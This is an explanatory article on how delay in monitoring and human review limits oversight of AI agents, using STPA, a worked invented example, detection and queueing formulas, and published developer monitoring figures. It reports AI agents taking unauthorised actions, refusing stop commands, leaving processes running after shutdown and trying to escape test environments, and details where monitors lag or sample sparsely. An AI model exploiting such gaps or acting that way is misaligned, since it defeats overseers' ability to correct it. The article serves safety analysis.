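# Feedback delay in human oversight of AI agents, and how to estimate the longest delay that can be tolerated

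## The control loop between an AI agent and its overseer

An AI agent is a software system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or changing files, with limited supervision. Its overseer is the person or team who watches it and can correct or stop it. The overseer usually learns of an action some time later, through a log entry or an alert. They then need time to read it and decide what to do, and the resulting command takes time to work. The total delay an organisation can tolerate depends on how fast the agent works, how fast its mistakes spread, and what the overseer has to do about them.

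*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Feedback delay matters most for the other 32%, which run longer without intervention.

### Safety as a control problem

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces a constraint on a system's behaviour. For example, a ferry must not leave port with its car deck doors open, and a spacecraft's descent engines must run until it lands. Such constraints can be violated without any part breaking. The Mars Polar Lander's software mistook noise from sensors in the landing legs for a touchdown and shut down the engines. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook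 on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that finds hazards by examining control loops.

In a control loop, a controller acts on a process, receives information about the result, and acts again. When a person oversees an agent, the overseer is the controller and the agent is the process. The overseer might stop the agent, change its instructions or withdraw a permission, and gets feedback from logs, alerts and the agent's own reports. The agent is also a controller, since it acts on the files or records beneath it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) draw a control hierarchy for a coding agent inside an AI company, with a safety team at the top, then a software engineer, then the agent, then the company's code.

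Leveson lists four conditions that any controller has to meet. Applied to an overseer, they come to this:

- a goal, such as keeping the number of damaged records below a set figure;
- a way to affect the agent;
- a way to observe the agent and its surroundings;
- a model of the process, meaning a working picture of what the agent is doing and what state its surroundings are in.

An overseer's ability to affect the agent depends on more than a stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also includes the overseer's authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and treats whether any intervention is feasible at that moment as a separate question.

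Leveson calls a controller's working picture of the system it controls a process model. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature and the target, while an air traffic controller's holds many aircraft and the ways each could move next. Both models contain the current state, the relationships that ought to hold, and the ways the state can change. A human's process model is usually called a mental model. Like other controllers, humans use it to choose actions and update it from feedback. For example, the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ferry out of port because in his mental model the doors were shut, when they were open.

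A process model can therefore be no better than the feedback it is based on. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that seemed to confirm it had moved but showed only that power had reached it. An agent's report that it has completed a task can mislead in the same way if nobody checks the files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes current agents for presenting their processing in their own way, which leaves the overseer to build a mental model from a very large and mixed stream of information.

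### Feedback latency and loop delay

Process engineers explain the delay in a loop with a driver who brakes to avoid a collision. In Control Global's *What Does a Car Collision Teach us about Process Control Tips*, the driver recognises the danger, decides, and moves a leg to the brake, and the car then takes time to slow down. Recognition is only the opening stretch, and the cars may still hit each other if the driver recognises the danger at once and the brakes are poor. Oversight of an agent has the same shape:

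```
  agent       monitor      overseer     overseer     response
  acts        flags it     learns       decides      takes effect
  |-----------|------------|------------|------------|
  |<-- feedback latency -->|
  |<------------------ loop delay ------------------>|
```

Feedback latency is the time from an agent's action until information about it reaches the overseer. Time that an alert sits unread in a queue counts towards feedback latency, because the alert has not yet reached anyone. Loop delay is the time from the action until the overseer's response takes effect, so it includes feedback latency. ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, similarly measures the delay of an industrial loop from any starting point back to the same point.

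Improving the first of these quantities does not necessarily improve the second by as much. A dashboard that refreshes every second does not shorten the wait for a reviewer who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues separate the two problems. In one of their scenarios, the signal exists but waits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the controller. In another, which they call procedural delay, the controller correctly sees the need to act, but the organisation's decision process uses up the time available to do so.

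Anyone judging whether a stop came in time also has to count the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a fault until a monitor or person flags it. If a monitor misses the first twenty faulty actions and flags the next one, the loop can look quick when measured from the flagged action, even though the harm began earlier.

Slower feedback is sometimes more useful. In Leveson's example of public drinking water, measuring the chlorine left in the water gives a quick hint of contamination, while laboratory analysis of a sample gives a more accurate answer later. She finds a use for both. Similarly, an automated monitor can flag a problem with an AI agent quickly, while a human reviewer takes longer but gives a more careful answer. Much of the delay in overseeing agents comes from waiting for that answer.

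### How delay defeats the overseer

Delay can cause three different breakdowns, and a loop that is quick enough to avoid one of them may still suffer from another.

The simplest failure caused by delay is a stop command that arrives after the harm. Leveson distinguishes passive controls, such as a fence, which protect just by being present, from active controls, which must detect, measure and diagnose a problem and respond to it before the loss occurs. A human overseer with a stop command is an active control. Carlucci and colleagues give an AI example in which the safety team sends the command to kill an instance of the agent after the agent has already produced harmful outputs. The command was correct and would have worked earlier. The longest tolerable delay here is the available time, which runs from the start of a fault until its harm can no longer be kept within the accepted limit.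 This time is shorter in tightly coupled systems, where one failure quickly sets off others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that events in such systems escalate before operators can understand and correct them.

The loop can also break down when a decision rests on an outdated process model, built from information that was true when the monitor collected it but no longer is. Leveson notes that time lags alone can make a process model wrong for short periods. Suppose a reviewer reads that an agent has damaged a set of files and orders a restore from last night's backup. Meanwhile, a colleague has repaired the files by hand, and the restore wipes out the repair. The reviewer missed no deadline, and a slower reviewer who checked the files again would have done better. Outdated information is less of a problem for a plain stop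 command than for a repair, because stopping is often sensible across a range of situations. But stopping an agent halfway through a transfer between two systems can leave both in a worse state.

The remaining breakdown occurs only with repeated corrections. Someone using an unfamiliar shower may turn the tap further because the water is still cold, and then all the heat arrives at once. Similarly, an overseer who sees too many risky edits in an agent's reports may tighten its rules. The next reports still describe work done under the old rules, so the overseer tightens them again, and the agent ends up refusing ordinary work. The overseer then loosens the rules too far. Leveson notes that a controller with delayed feedback has to predict when an earlier action has taken effect. Delay also limits how strongly a controller can safely correct errors. ISA Interchange criticises a simulation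 that left out delay, because a controller in such a simulation can keep improving by responding more strongly to errors.

The tolerable delay is the longest loop delay at which the overseer can still do a stated task to a stated standard, so it differs from task to task. For stopping a fault, it depends on how the harm grows. For acting on a current picture, it depends on how often the relevant facts change, and for steady correction, on how strongly the overseer reacts. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* show how to state such a limit. In their example, a computer runs a chemical reactor in which a catalyst starts a reaction that gives off heat and water provides cooling. The safety constraint is that the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. This specifies the controller, the action and the starting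 moment, but finding X requires knowledge of that reactor.

Few published figures on AI agents come in this form. Carlucci and colleagues take a 30-minute monitoring latency from public material on AI companies' safeguards and ask whether it is adequate, given how fast agents act. The answer depends on the task. Half an hour may be soon enough to spot a slow decline in the quality of an agent's code, but too late to stop an agent that is deleting a database. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and did not confirm that their scenarios occur in practice, so their work shows where delay could defeat a real safeguard but not how often it does.

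### Approval before an action and review after it

In all these cases the agent acts first and the overseer responds. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes this arrangement, in which a person inspects the result, as common, along with one in which the agent pauses for confirmation before a consequential action. In a mixed form, the agent runs until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then stops for a decision.

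When an agent must wait for approval before acting, delay causes idle time, but the action does no harm while the request waits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents on long tasks that pause, notify a person by email or chat, and resume on approval. Pausing protects against stopping that action too late, but the person may still decide based on outdated information. If the request sits overnight, they may approve an action that was sensible yesterday but no longer is.

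People also have limited attention, so developers rarely ask for approval of everything. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for running coding agents and found that 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. It also cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the checkpoint should be at the irreversible step. If the agent asks only after taking that step, the exchange is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

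Review after the action works where someone can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of banks, which catch some fraud only afterwards but still in time to reverse the payment. They add that such review depends on detecting the failure and on how quickly someone repairs the harm. In practice, a company may believe that it checks an agent's code before accepting it, when one of the checks comes afterwards. Carlucci and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after an agent's session has ended, so the monitor's risk score may appear after a reviewer has accepted the code.

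### A worked case

In this example, the company and all figures are invented. The company uses an agent to edit its customer records without waiting for approval. One day a fault causes the agent to start corrupting records. A single edit can change many records, and later edits draw on earlier ones, so the damage spreads faster the longer it continues. An automated monitor checks the edits and sends suspicious cases to one reviewer, who can stop the agent. The reviewer is the overseer, and the monitor is part of the feedback. The case that would reveal the fault joins the same queue as every other flagged case.

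| Quantity | Figure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the agent | 20 actions a minute | How much the agent does while a case waits |
| Records corrupted at first | 100 | The deadline for a stop |
| Growth of the damage | Doubles every 15 minutes | The deadline for a stop |
| Most the company accepts | 6,400 corrupted records | The deadline for a stop |
| Flagged cases arriving | Five an hour on average | How long a case waits |
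| Cases the reviewer can handle | Six an hour on average | How long a case waits |
| Time for a stop command to work | One minute | The last stretch of the loop delay |
| Change in something that matters to the reviewer's decision | Every 10 minutes on average | How soon the reviewer's picture goes out of date |

The "something that matters" could be which group of customers the agent is working on, or whether a colleague has already begun a repair. The table gives averages, but some cases take the reviewer much longer than others, and flagged cases sometimes arrive in bunches. The table also omits how long the monitor takes to flag the fault, which a real company could learn only by measuring its own system.

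## Drawing the loop and finding where delay enters

The company in the worked case has to find where its loop loses time before it can judge whether the loop is quick enough. It can do this with STPA, which has four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list how each command could be unsafe, and trace what could cause those unsafe commands. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate the method, report that in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, often ones in which no part had failed. This suits the problem of delay, because a monitor, a reviewer and a stop command can each work as designed and still take too long together.

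### Naming the loss and the hazard

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For the company, one loss would be customers getting the wrong service because their records are wrong. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In the worked case, the hazard is that the database holds more than 6,400 corrupted records. Whether a customer is harmed then depends partly on luck, such as whether anyone uses a bad record before somebody repairs it.

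"The reviewer is slow" is a poor choice of hazard because it is only one possible cause. An analyst who started there could easily miss a monitor that flags the fault an hour late.

Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the database must never hold more than 6,400 corrupted records. The analyst can then ask what the company has to control to meet it, and write a more specific constraint. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft, which must begin braking within a stated number of seconds of landing. The company's equivalent is that the agent must stop within X minutes of the fault starting.

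Carlucci and colleagues describe a hazard in which an agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Their matching constraint requires detection and intervention to be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety. Otherwise, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. Read literally, this constraint is too strict for the worked case. The company's agent acts every three seconds, and no reviewer could intervene that fast. But the company can tolerate some corrupted records, so it needs to compare the loop delay with the time the damage takes to reach the limit.

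### Drawing the control structure

The next step is a diagram in which commands run downwards and information runs upwards. For the worked case it looks like this:

```
                  reviewer
                  |      ^
     stop command |      | flagged cases
                  |      |
                  |    queue
                  |      ^
                  |      |
                  |   monitor
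                  v      ^
                agent    |
                  |      |
            edits |      | edits to check
                  v      |
              customer records
```

An arrow means only that a path exists, not that a message always arrives or that the agent always obeys. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a rough diagram and adding detail later, and note that drawing one can be enough to expose a flaw.

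This diagram shows two problems. Everything the reviewer knows about the agent comes through the monitor and the queue, so a delay in either delays all of it. There is also no arrow for confirming to the reviewer that a stop command has worked. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that an earlier command succeeded because nothing shows otherwise. If the company's stop command failed, the reviewer might move on to the next case and learn of the failure only after the monitor had flagged another bad edit and that edit had waited its turn in the queue.

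### Listing the ways a stop can be unsafe

A command is safe or unsafe only in a context, and STPA gives four ways in which it can be unsafe. Applied to "stop the agent", they are:

| Way of being unsafe | In the worked case |
|---|---|
| The reviewer does not give the command | The agent goes on corrupting records |
| The reviewer gives it when it does harm | The agent is working normally, or is halfway through changing a set of linked records |
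| The reviewer gives it too early or too late | The agent cannot stop within X minutes of the start of the fault |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a stop command has no duration |

Restarting the agent is a separate command and needs its own table. One entry in that table would be a restart before anyone has fixed the fault.

Leveson and Thomas say the context must describe the true state of the system, not what the controller believes about it. The X minutes before the deadline therefore start at the fault rather than the alert, and they include the detection delay. The stop command takes a minute to work, so the reviewer has to send it at least a minute before the deadline.

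The second row is a reason not to simply press the reviewer to act faster, because a hurried reviewer will stop a healthy agent more often. Carlucci and colleagues list both errors for the engineer in their study, who can kill an instance of the agent before it is clear that the agent has stopped responding, or only after it has refused several commands. For the safety team, they count "kill instance" as late when it is sent after the agent has already produced harmful outputs. By that standard, every stop in the worked case would be late, because the company's fault does harm from its first edit. A company that accepts some damage has to define lateness by an amount of damage or a length of time.

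### Tracing where the time goes

The last step is to look for the causes of delay, which fall into two groups. Either the controller gives the command late, or it gives the command in time and something further along delays it. Leveson and Thomas find both in an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brake controller may process its inputs slowly, or it may detect the landing late because a filter delays the wheel-speed signal. It may also send the command promptly to brakes that respond slowly. Engineers add the filter on purpose, even though it causes delay. A second check on a monitor's alerts, added to spare the reviewer from false alarms, adds delay in the same way.

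Going round the diagram for the worked case gives this list:

| Where time is lost | How | What the example's figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| In the records | The first bad edits look like ordinary ones | Nothing |
| At the monitor | It checks edits in batches, or misses the early bad ones | Nothing |
| Between monitor and queue | Software filters, summarises and sends the alert | Nothing |
| In the queue | The case waits behind other flagged cases | Five cases arrive an hour and the reviewer can handle six |
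| With the reviewer, reading | The reviewer works out what the agent has been doing | Part of the time per case |
| With the reviewer, deciding | The reviewer double-checks, or hesitates to halt useful work | Part of the time per case |
| On the way back to the agent | The stop command takes time to work | One minute, or up to 20 more actions |
| After the stop | Other systems go on using corrupted records they have already copied | Nothing |

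The three rows before the queue make up the feedback the company has never timed. A list like this will miss any step that the diagram misses. If the reviewer had to get a manager's approval before stopping the agent, the diagram would need another box and the list another row.

Carlucci and colleagues took the same step for their coding agent and identified 35 general types of scenario. They trace four of these to the safety team's late "kill instance" command. They name procedural delay, missing or delayed feedback, volume (routine data buries the signal), and prior propagation (automated systems have already picked up the harmful output when the command arrives).

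Hiring more reviewers might help with the queue and the volume of data, but it would not speed up a slow approval process. Prior propagation is a different problem, because the damage may continue elsewhere even if the agent stops promptly. The engineer's late "kill instance" has other causes too, some of them human. The engineer may know the right action but expect to suffer for taking it, or may have seen so many harmless warnings that a real one no longer stands out.

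Several of the other types concern the stop itself. A shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation can wait indefinitely if the agent does not respond. Processes that the agent started may keep running after the shutdown. A stop can also interrupt a job halfway, so the company should find out what its agent does when someone stops it in the middle of an edit.

### Three methods applied to an AI developer

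Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two other methods. They assumed that a generic AI developer already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could do, and asked whether serious risks remained.

In the first method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, the researchers combined published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws into one description of how such a developer intends to control its agents, and looked for gaps in it. The description covers monitoring in some detail. An automated monitor flags a session, a second stage filters and summarises the flagged cases, and a small team reads a minority of them and can escalate a case to an incident-response team. Each handover can add delay. Most of the questions the researchers raised here were about quantities, such as whether monitoring is fast enough to keep up with the agent and whether there are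 enough reviewers for the amount of code.

The published material has much less on who holds authority. It names an officer who can approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but it mentions a power to pause or restrict a model without saying who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that this role is unassigned in practice. If it were, staff would have to work out who could give the order while the agent was still running.

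The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's work and in software can combine into a bad outcome even when nothing has failed. This method, rather than STPA, showed that risk scores can arrive after a reviewer has merged the agent's code into the shared codebase. In that case the reviewer decides without them, using the developer's endorsement, the company's standing rules, the code and the agent's explanation of it. STPA had shown that late feedback could defeat a stop, and this analysis located a delay at a specific handover, between the monitor and the merge.

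It also suggests that delays grow. As staff use the agent more, the same reviewers have more code to check and the same analysts have more flagged sessions to examine. The company may also relax its rules gradually, each time for a sensible reason. A loop timed in January could therefore be slower by June, even though no one decided to slow it.

The evidence for all this is limited because it comes from public documents, which describe how the work is supposed to happen. The third method is meant to study how it actually happens. Without operational data, Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the scenarios by likelihood or severity. They say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards. One language model instance generated about 250 detailed scenarios, and another grouped them into the general types. The researchers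 treat the result as a list of candidates for a developer to check against its own systems. The list is useful for that purpose, and the finding about the late risk score is the easiest item to check, since a developer could compare the time of each score with the time of the merge.

### Delay on the way back to the agent

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to build a general table of prompts for people analysing systems that contain AI. They discuss delay only briefly. Feedback can arrive late through the sensors, which here are whatever reports on the agent, and commands can arrive late through the actuators, which are whatever carries out the overseer's decision. Both probably travel over ordinary computer networks, which can be slow or lose data.

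Their more useful point is that an actuator can include people. In their invented example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag planned bombings. The overseers decide to have the agent look for threats worded in a new way, but the change has to go through testing, a release schedule and perhaps an approval process. The agent misses those threats until the change takes effect. Likewise, the company in the worked case can stop its agent in a minute, but correcting the agent's instructions and testing the result would probably take much longer, so the same reviewer has a different loop delay for each command.

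Barrett and colleagues also discuss an overseer who cannot keep up with the agent at all and has to act on predictions instead of feedback. Predictions about a fast and complex system may well be poor. The overseer's process model can also become outdated. In the chat example, the people under surveillance adopt new code words or the agent's behaviour changes, while the overseers keep their old assumptions. Barrett and colleagues do not say how long this takes. They worked with a single loop, in which a person oversees a system containing AI, and left out the layers of management and regulation above it.

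### Loops above the loop

Those layers matter because the reviewer is also under someone's control. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes safety control as a stack of loops. Engineers and operators control the equipment, managers control the engineers and operators, and regulators and legislators control the company. Each level sends down rules or resources and receives reports in return, and each has its own time lag. Standards, for example, can take years to write or revise, and the technology may have changed by then.

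The material that Carlucci and colleagues collected shows the range of delays. The half-hour wait for a human reviewer is at the short end. Under SB 53, a California law on developers of the most advanced AI models, a company has 15 days to report a safety incident to the regulator, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Every quarter, it must also summarise the catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models. These last two are legal limits on delay in the upper loops, and actual delays may differ.

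A regulator cannot stop an agent that is corrupting records this afternoon, but the upper loops determine how well the lowest one works. In the worked case, a manager, not the reviewer, would decide how many reviewers to employ and how sensitive to make the monitor. If the manager hears about a growing queue only months later, every stop in the meantime will be slower than necessary. The lowest loop can also change much faster than the upper loops can respond. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitors may still use settings chosen for the old model.

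Leveson describes one way to cope with these lags: giving decisions to lower levels, where information arrives sooner. Leveson and Thomas give the example of letting several operators abort an operation without going through a chain of command. The operators can then act quickly, but each may assume that another will abort.

### The number STPA leaves blank

In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft brake example, a brake command is unsafe if it comes "too late (>TBD seconds)" after touchdown. TBD means "to be determined", but STPA has no step for determining it. The control structure shows who can command and inform whom, but it cannot be simulated to find how long anything takes. The method also concentrates on the worst case. Analysts list an action as unsafe if it could lead to a hazard, even when safeguards exist, and they do not have to estimate how often it would happen or how much delay the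 system could absorb first.

After four steps, the company has a requirement that the agent stop within X minutes of the start of a fault, and a list of eight places where delay could enter the loop. It still has to calculate X and time its own loop, because four of them have no figure for the delay.

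## Measuring how long detection and review take

Of the four delays in the worked case that have no figure, three come between the first bad edit and the reviewer's queue. The company can measure them by recording when a case reaches each of these moments, with every system set to the same clock:

| Moment | Where the company finds the time |
|---|---|
| The agent makes its first faulty edit | Reconstruction after an incident, or the known start of a deliberate test |
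| The monitor checks that edit | The monitor's log |
| The monitor raises an alert | The monitor's log |
| The alert joins the queue | The queue software's log |
| The reviewer opens the case | The queue software's log |

The first three times give the detection delay, and the last three show how long the alert takes to pass through software and how long it waits for a person.

The logs contain every time in this table except the first, when the fault began. An investigator usually has to work back from the damage to find it, and two careful people can reach different answers. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers had a language model read 95 failed agent runs in full and mark the earliest error that led to each failure. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model placed the start of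 the fault before that step in 37 of those 88 runs. The company in the worked case should count from the first edit that corrupted a record, because the damage starts growing then.

A fault can begin long before its symptom appears. In the same study, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Many of these runs had only about ten steps, so the proportions may not hold for an agent that works all day.

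A tester who plants a fault knows when it began, so nobody has to work that out afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with planted attacks, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They construct transcripts containing the kind of harmful action that a misaligned agent might take, and check whether the monitor flags them. GovAI recommends that companies also report the time between an attack and its detection. Companies cannot measure that time with a finished transcript, so the company in the worked case would have to run its planted fault through the live monitor, on a test copy of the records. GovAI also warns that detection rates from planted attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones, and the same must be true of delays.

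The company should record each delay it measures, because a mean can hide the longest ones. Suppose it plants ten faults, and the monitor flags nine of them after ten minutes and the last after ten hours. The mean is 69 minutes, which is far from every measured delay. The median of ten minutes is the typical delay, and the maximum of ten hours is the longest observed. Ten tests are too few to reveal much about rare long delays. With 59 tests, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar faults would take no longer to flag than the slowest one in the tests.

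The record should also include faults that nobody flags. Among the 95 failed runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, but a problem was flagged in only 31%, so an average over the flagged runs would ignore most of the failures. GovAI similarly criticizes Anthropic's published figures, which give the share of planted attacks that the monitor flags but not the share that gets past later filters to a human reviewer. If one planted fault in ten never reaches the reviewer, no length of time will cover 95% of faults.

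### How long the monitor takes to detect a fault

A single odd edit is weak evidence that an agent has gone wrong, so a monitor that raised an alert at every one would swamp the reviewer. Waiting for near-certainty, however, would let the damage spread. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off. Its standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection.

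For each edit, the monitor divides the probability that a faulty agent would make it by the probability that a healthy agent would, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. This score is positive if the edit is more typical of a faulty agent and negative if it is more typical of a healthy one. The monitor keeps a running total of the scores but never lets it fall below zero, so a long period of good work cannot mask a new fault. When the total reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alert.

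These scores are in nats, a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. One nat multiplies the odds that the agent is faulty by *e*, about 2.72, and 0.05 nats raises the odds by about 5%. For example, a monitor might mark 10% of a healthy agent's edits as suspicious and 21% of a faulty agent's. A suspicious edit then scores ln(0.21/0.10), or +0.74, and any other edit scores ln(0.79/0.90), or −0.13. Once the agent is faulty, the average score is 0.21 × 0.74 − 0.79 × 0.13, which is about 0.05 nats per edit. While the agent is healthy, the average score is negative and the total stays near zero.

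The threshold controls how often the monitor raises a false alarm. If the company wants at least 10,000 actions between false alarms on average, it can set the threshold at ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats. After a fault begins, the total climbs towards the threshold by the average evidence per action, so the mean delay is roughly:

```
  detection delay  ≈  ln(actions between false alarms) ÷ evidence per action
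                   ≈  ln(10,000) ÷ 0.05
                   ≈  184 actions
```

The agent in the worked case takes 20 actions a minute, so detection takes about 9.2 minutes.

The detection delay depends much more on how much evidence each action provides than on the rate of false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer, at one per 100,000 actions, adds only 46 actions, or 2.3 minutes, to the delay. But if each action provided 0.01 nats of evidence instead of 0.05, detection would take 921 actions, or 46 minutes. This could easily happen in the worked case, because the first bad edits look like ordinary ones.

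The result is an approximate mean, and individual delays vary around it. For the monitor that marks 10% and 21% of edits, the standard deviation is roughly half the mean, so some faults would take a quarter of an hour to detect. The formula also assumes that the company knows what faulty edits look like and that each edit supplies independent evidence. If an agent repeats one mistake in many similar edits, each edit adds less new evidence, so detection may take longer than the formula predicts.

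The 9.2-minute estimate also depends on the monitor checking every action as it happens. A monitor that runs once an hour adds half an hour on average. A monitor that checks a random quarter of actions has to wait for 737 actions to check the 184 it needs, which takes 37 minutes. If it checks 0.2% of them, detection takes more than three days.

Real monitors do examine shares of traffic like these. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's account of Anthropic's report on February to July 2026, gives the shares for the company's internal traffic. One monitor examined 25% of the more consequential actions from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. A separate monitor saw all of the longer reasoning from common agent setups, but not the instructions the model had received. The three-day figure is therefore not an estimate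 of Anthropic's own delay. Delay also depends on whether a company samples single actions or whole sessions. A monitor that samples sessions may catch a fault quickly in a session it reads, but it will miss any fault in a session it skips.

### How long a case waits for the reviewer

The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary randomly around their average. The average time a case spends in the system, counting both the wait and the review, is then:

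```
  mean time in system  =  1 ÷ (cases handled per hour − cases arriving per hour)
                       =  1 ÷ (6 − 5)
                       =  1 hour
```

Ten minutes of that hour are the review itself, and the other 50 are waiting. This may seem surprising, since the reviewer can handle more cases than arrive. But cases come in bunches, and the reviewer cannot save up the quiet spells for the busy ones. The closer arrivals get to capacity, the longer each bunch takes to clear:

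| Cases arriving an hour | Time per review | Mean time in the system | One case in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 2.2 hours | 6.6 hours |

One more minute per review more than doubles the average. If cases arrive as fast as reviewers can handle them, or faster, the backlog tends to keep growing and the average never stabilizes. The last column is another reason to record the whole distribution. With five cases an hour and ten-minute reviews, half of all cases are finished within 42 minutes, but one in 20 takes over three hours.

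In the worked example, the reviewer opens the case that reveals the fault about 59 minutes after the first bad edit, on average. Detection accounts for nine of those minutes and the queue for 50, and the agent takes nearly 1,200 actions in the meantime. The total excludes any time software takes to send the alert to the queue. The company can add the average delays, but it cannot add the slowest 5% of detections to the slowest 5% of waits, because the two usually don't coincide. To learn how long the slowest cases take, it has to time whole cases from the first bad edit.

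The monitor's sensitivity also affects the queue. The agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 actions means one about every eight hours. If the company made the monitor more sensitive and accepted one per 1,000, detection would be 2.3 minutes faster. But false alarms would rise by about 1.1 an hour, taking arrivals from five an hour to about 6.1, which is more than the reviewer can handle. If the company made the monitor less sensitive and accepted only one per 100,000, detection would be 2.3 minutes slower, but the average time in the queue and review would fall by nearly six minutes, so the case would be finished sooner overall.

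The simple model probably underestimates the delay for a real fault. A faulty agent may set off several alerts in a row, which join the queue together. The model also treats the reviewer as always on duty. If the reviewer goes home at 6 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m., an alert at 6.05 p.m. waits almost 15 hours.

A company can check its average without any of these assumptions by using Little's law, which holds for any stable queue. The mean time from a case's arrival to its completion equals the average number of unfinished cases divided by the arrival rate. If a team receives 50 cases a week and has an average of ten unfinished, the mean time is a fifth of a week, or about a day and a half.

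### What AI developers have published

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to Carlucci and colleagues, an AI model with access to the agents' reasoning and actions checks about 99.9% of this traffic, with a review latency of 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when the interaction ends, so the delay between an action and its review is the time left in the run plus up to 30 minutes.

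In a ten-minute session, the first action is at most 40 minutes old. In a day-long run, it is up to 24.5 hours old. If a fault entered 18% of the way through the day-long run, like the median fault in the 95 failed runs, it would be about 20 hours old. By the end of the day, an agent as fast as the one in the worked case would have taken 28,800 actions. Reviewing the day-long run faster would barely help, because nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the run to end.

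Runs of this length occur at AI developers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its staff often used its Claude Mythos Preview model for tasks lasting hours or a day (cited by Carlucci and colleagues). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes models that may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks". Neither statement gives the share of runs that last this long or how often someone checks on them. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems but counted steps instead of hours.

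Both companies have since introduced some monitoring that can act during a run. OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model because it took unauthorised actions. Some of these were series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor therefore follows the whole run as it develops, much as CUSUM accumulates weak evidence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

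OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the test used failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the company gives no figure for how quickly the monitor acts. The first version also interrupted too much work, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

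Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a classifier used in some of the company's riskiest work, its internal tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can't block an action that it fails to detect. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments. For most other internal use of agents, it expanded its offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen.

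Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about how many cases people review than about how long the cases wait. Anthropic's staff reviewed roughly 30 summaries a week in the spring, according to Carlucci and colleagues, and about 50 agent runs a week by August, according to ai.rud.is. OpenAI reported about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity in five months, or about 46 a week. If the companies also published the size of their backlogs, readers could use Little's law to calculate the average wait.

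Google DeepMind has published less about delay. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions a June 2026 roadmap for monitoring the company's internal agents, but no target for how quickly the monitoring should work. The roadmap warns that containing and overseeing the agents will become increasingly costly. GovAI knew of no developer besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about its offline monitoring.

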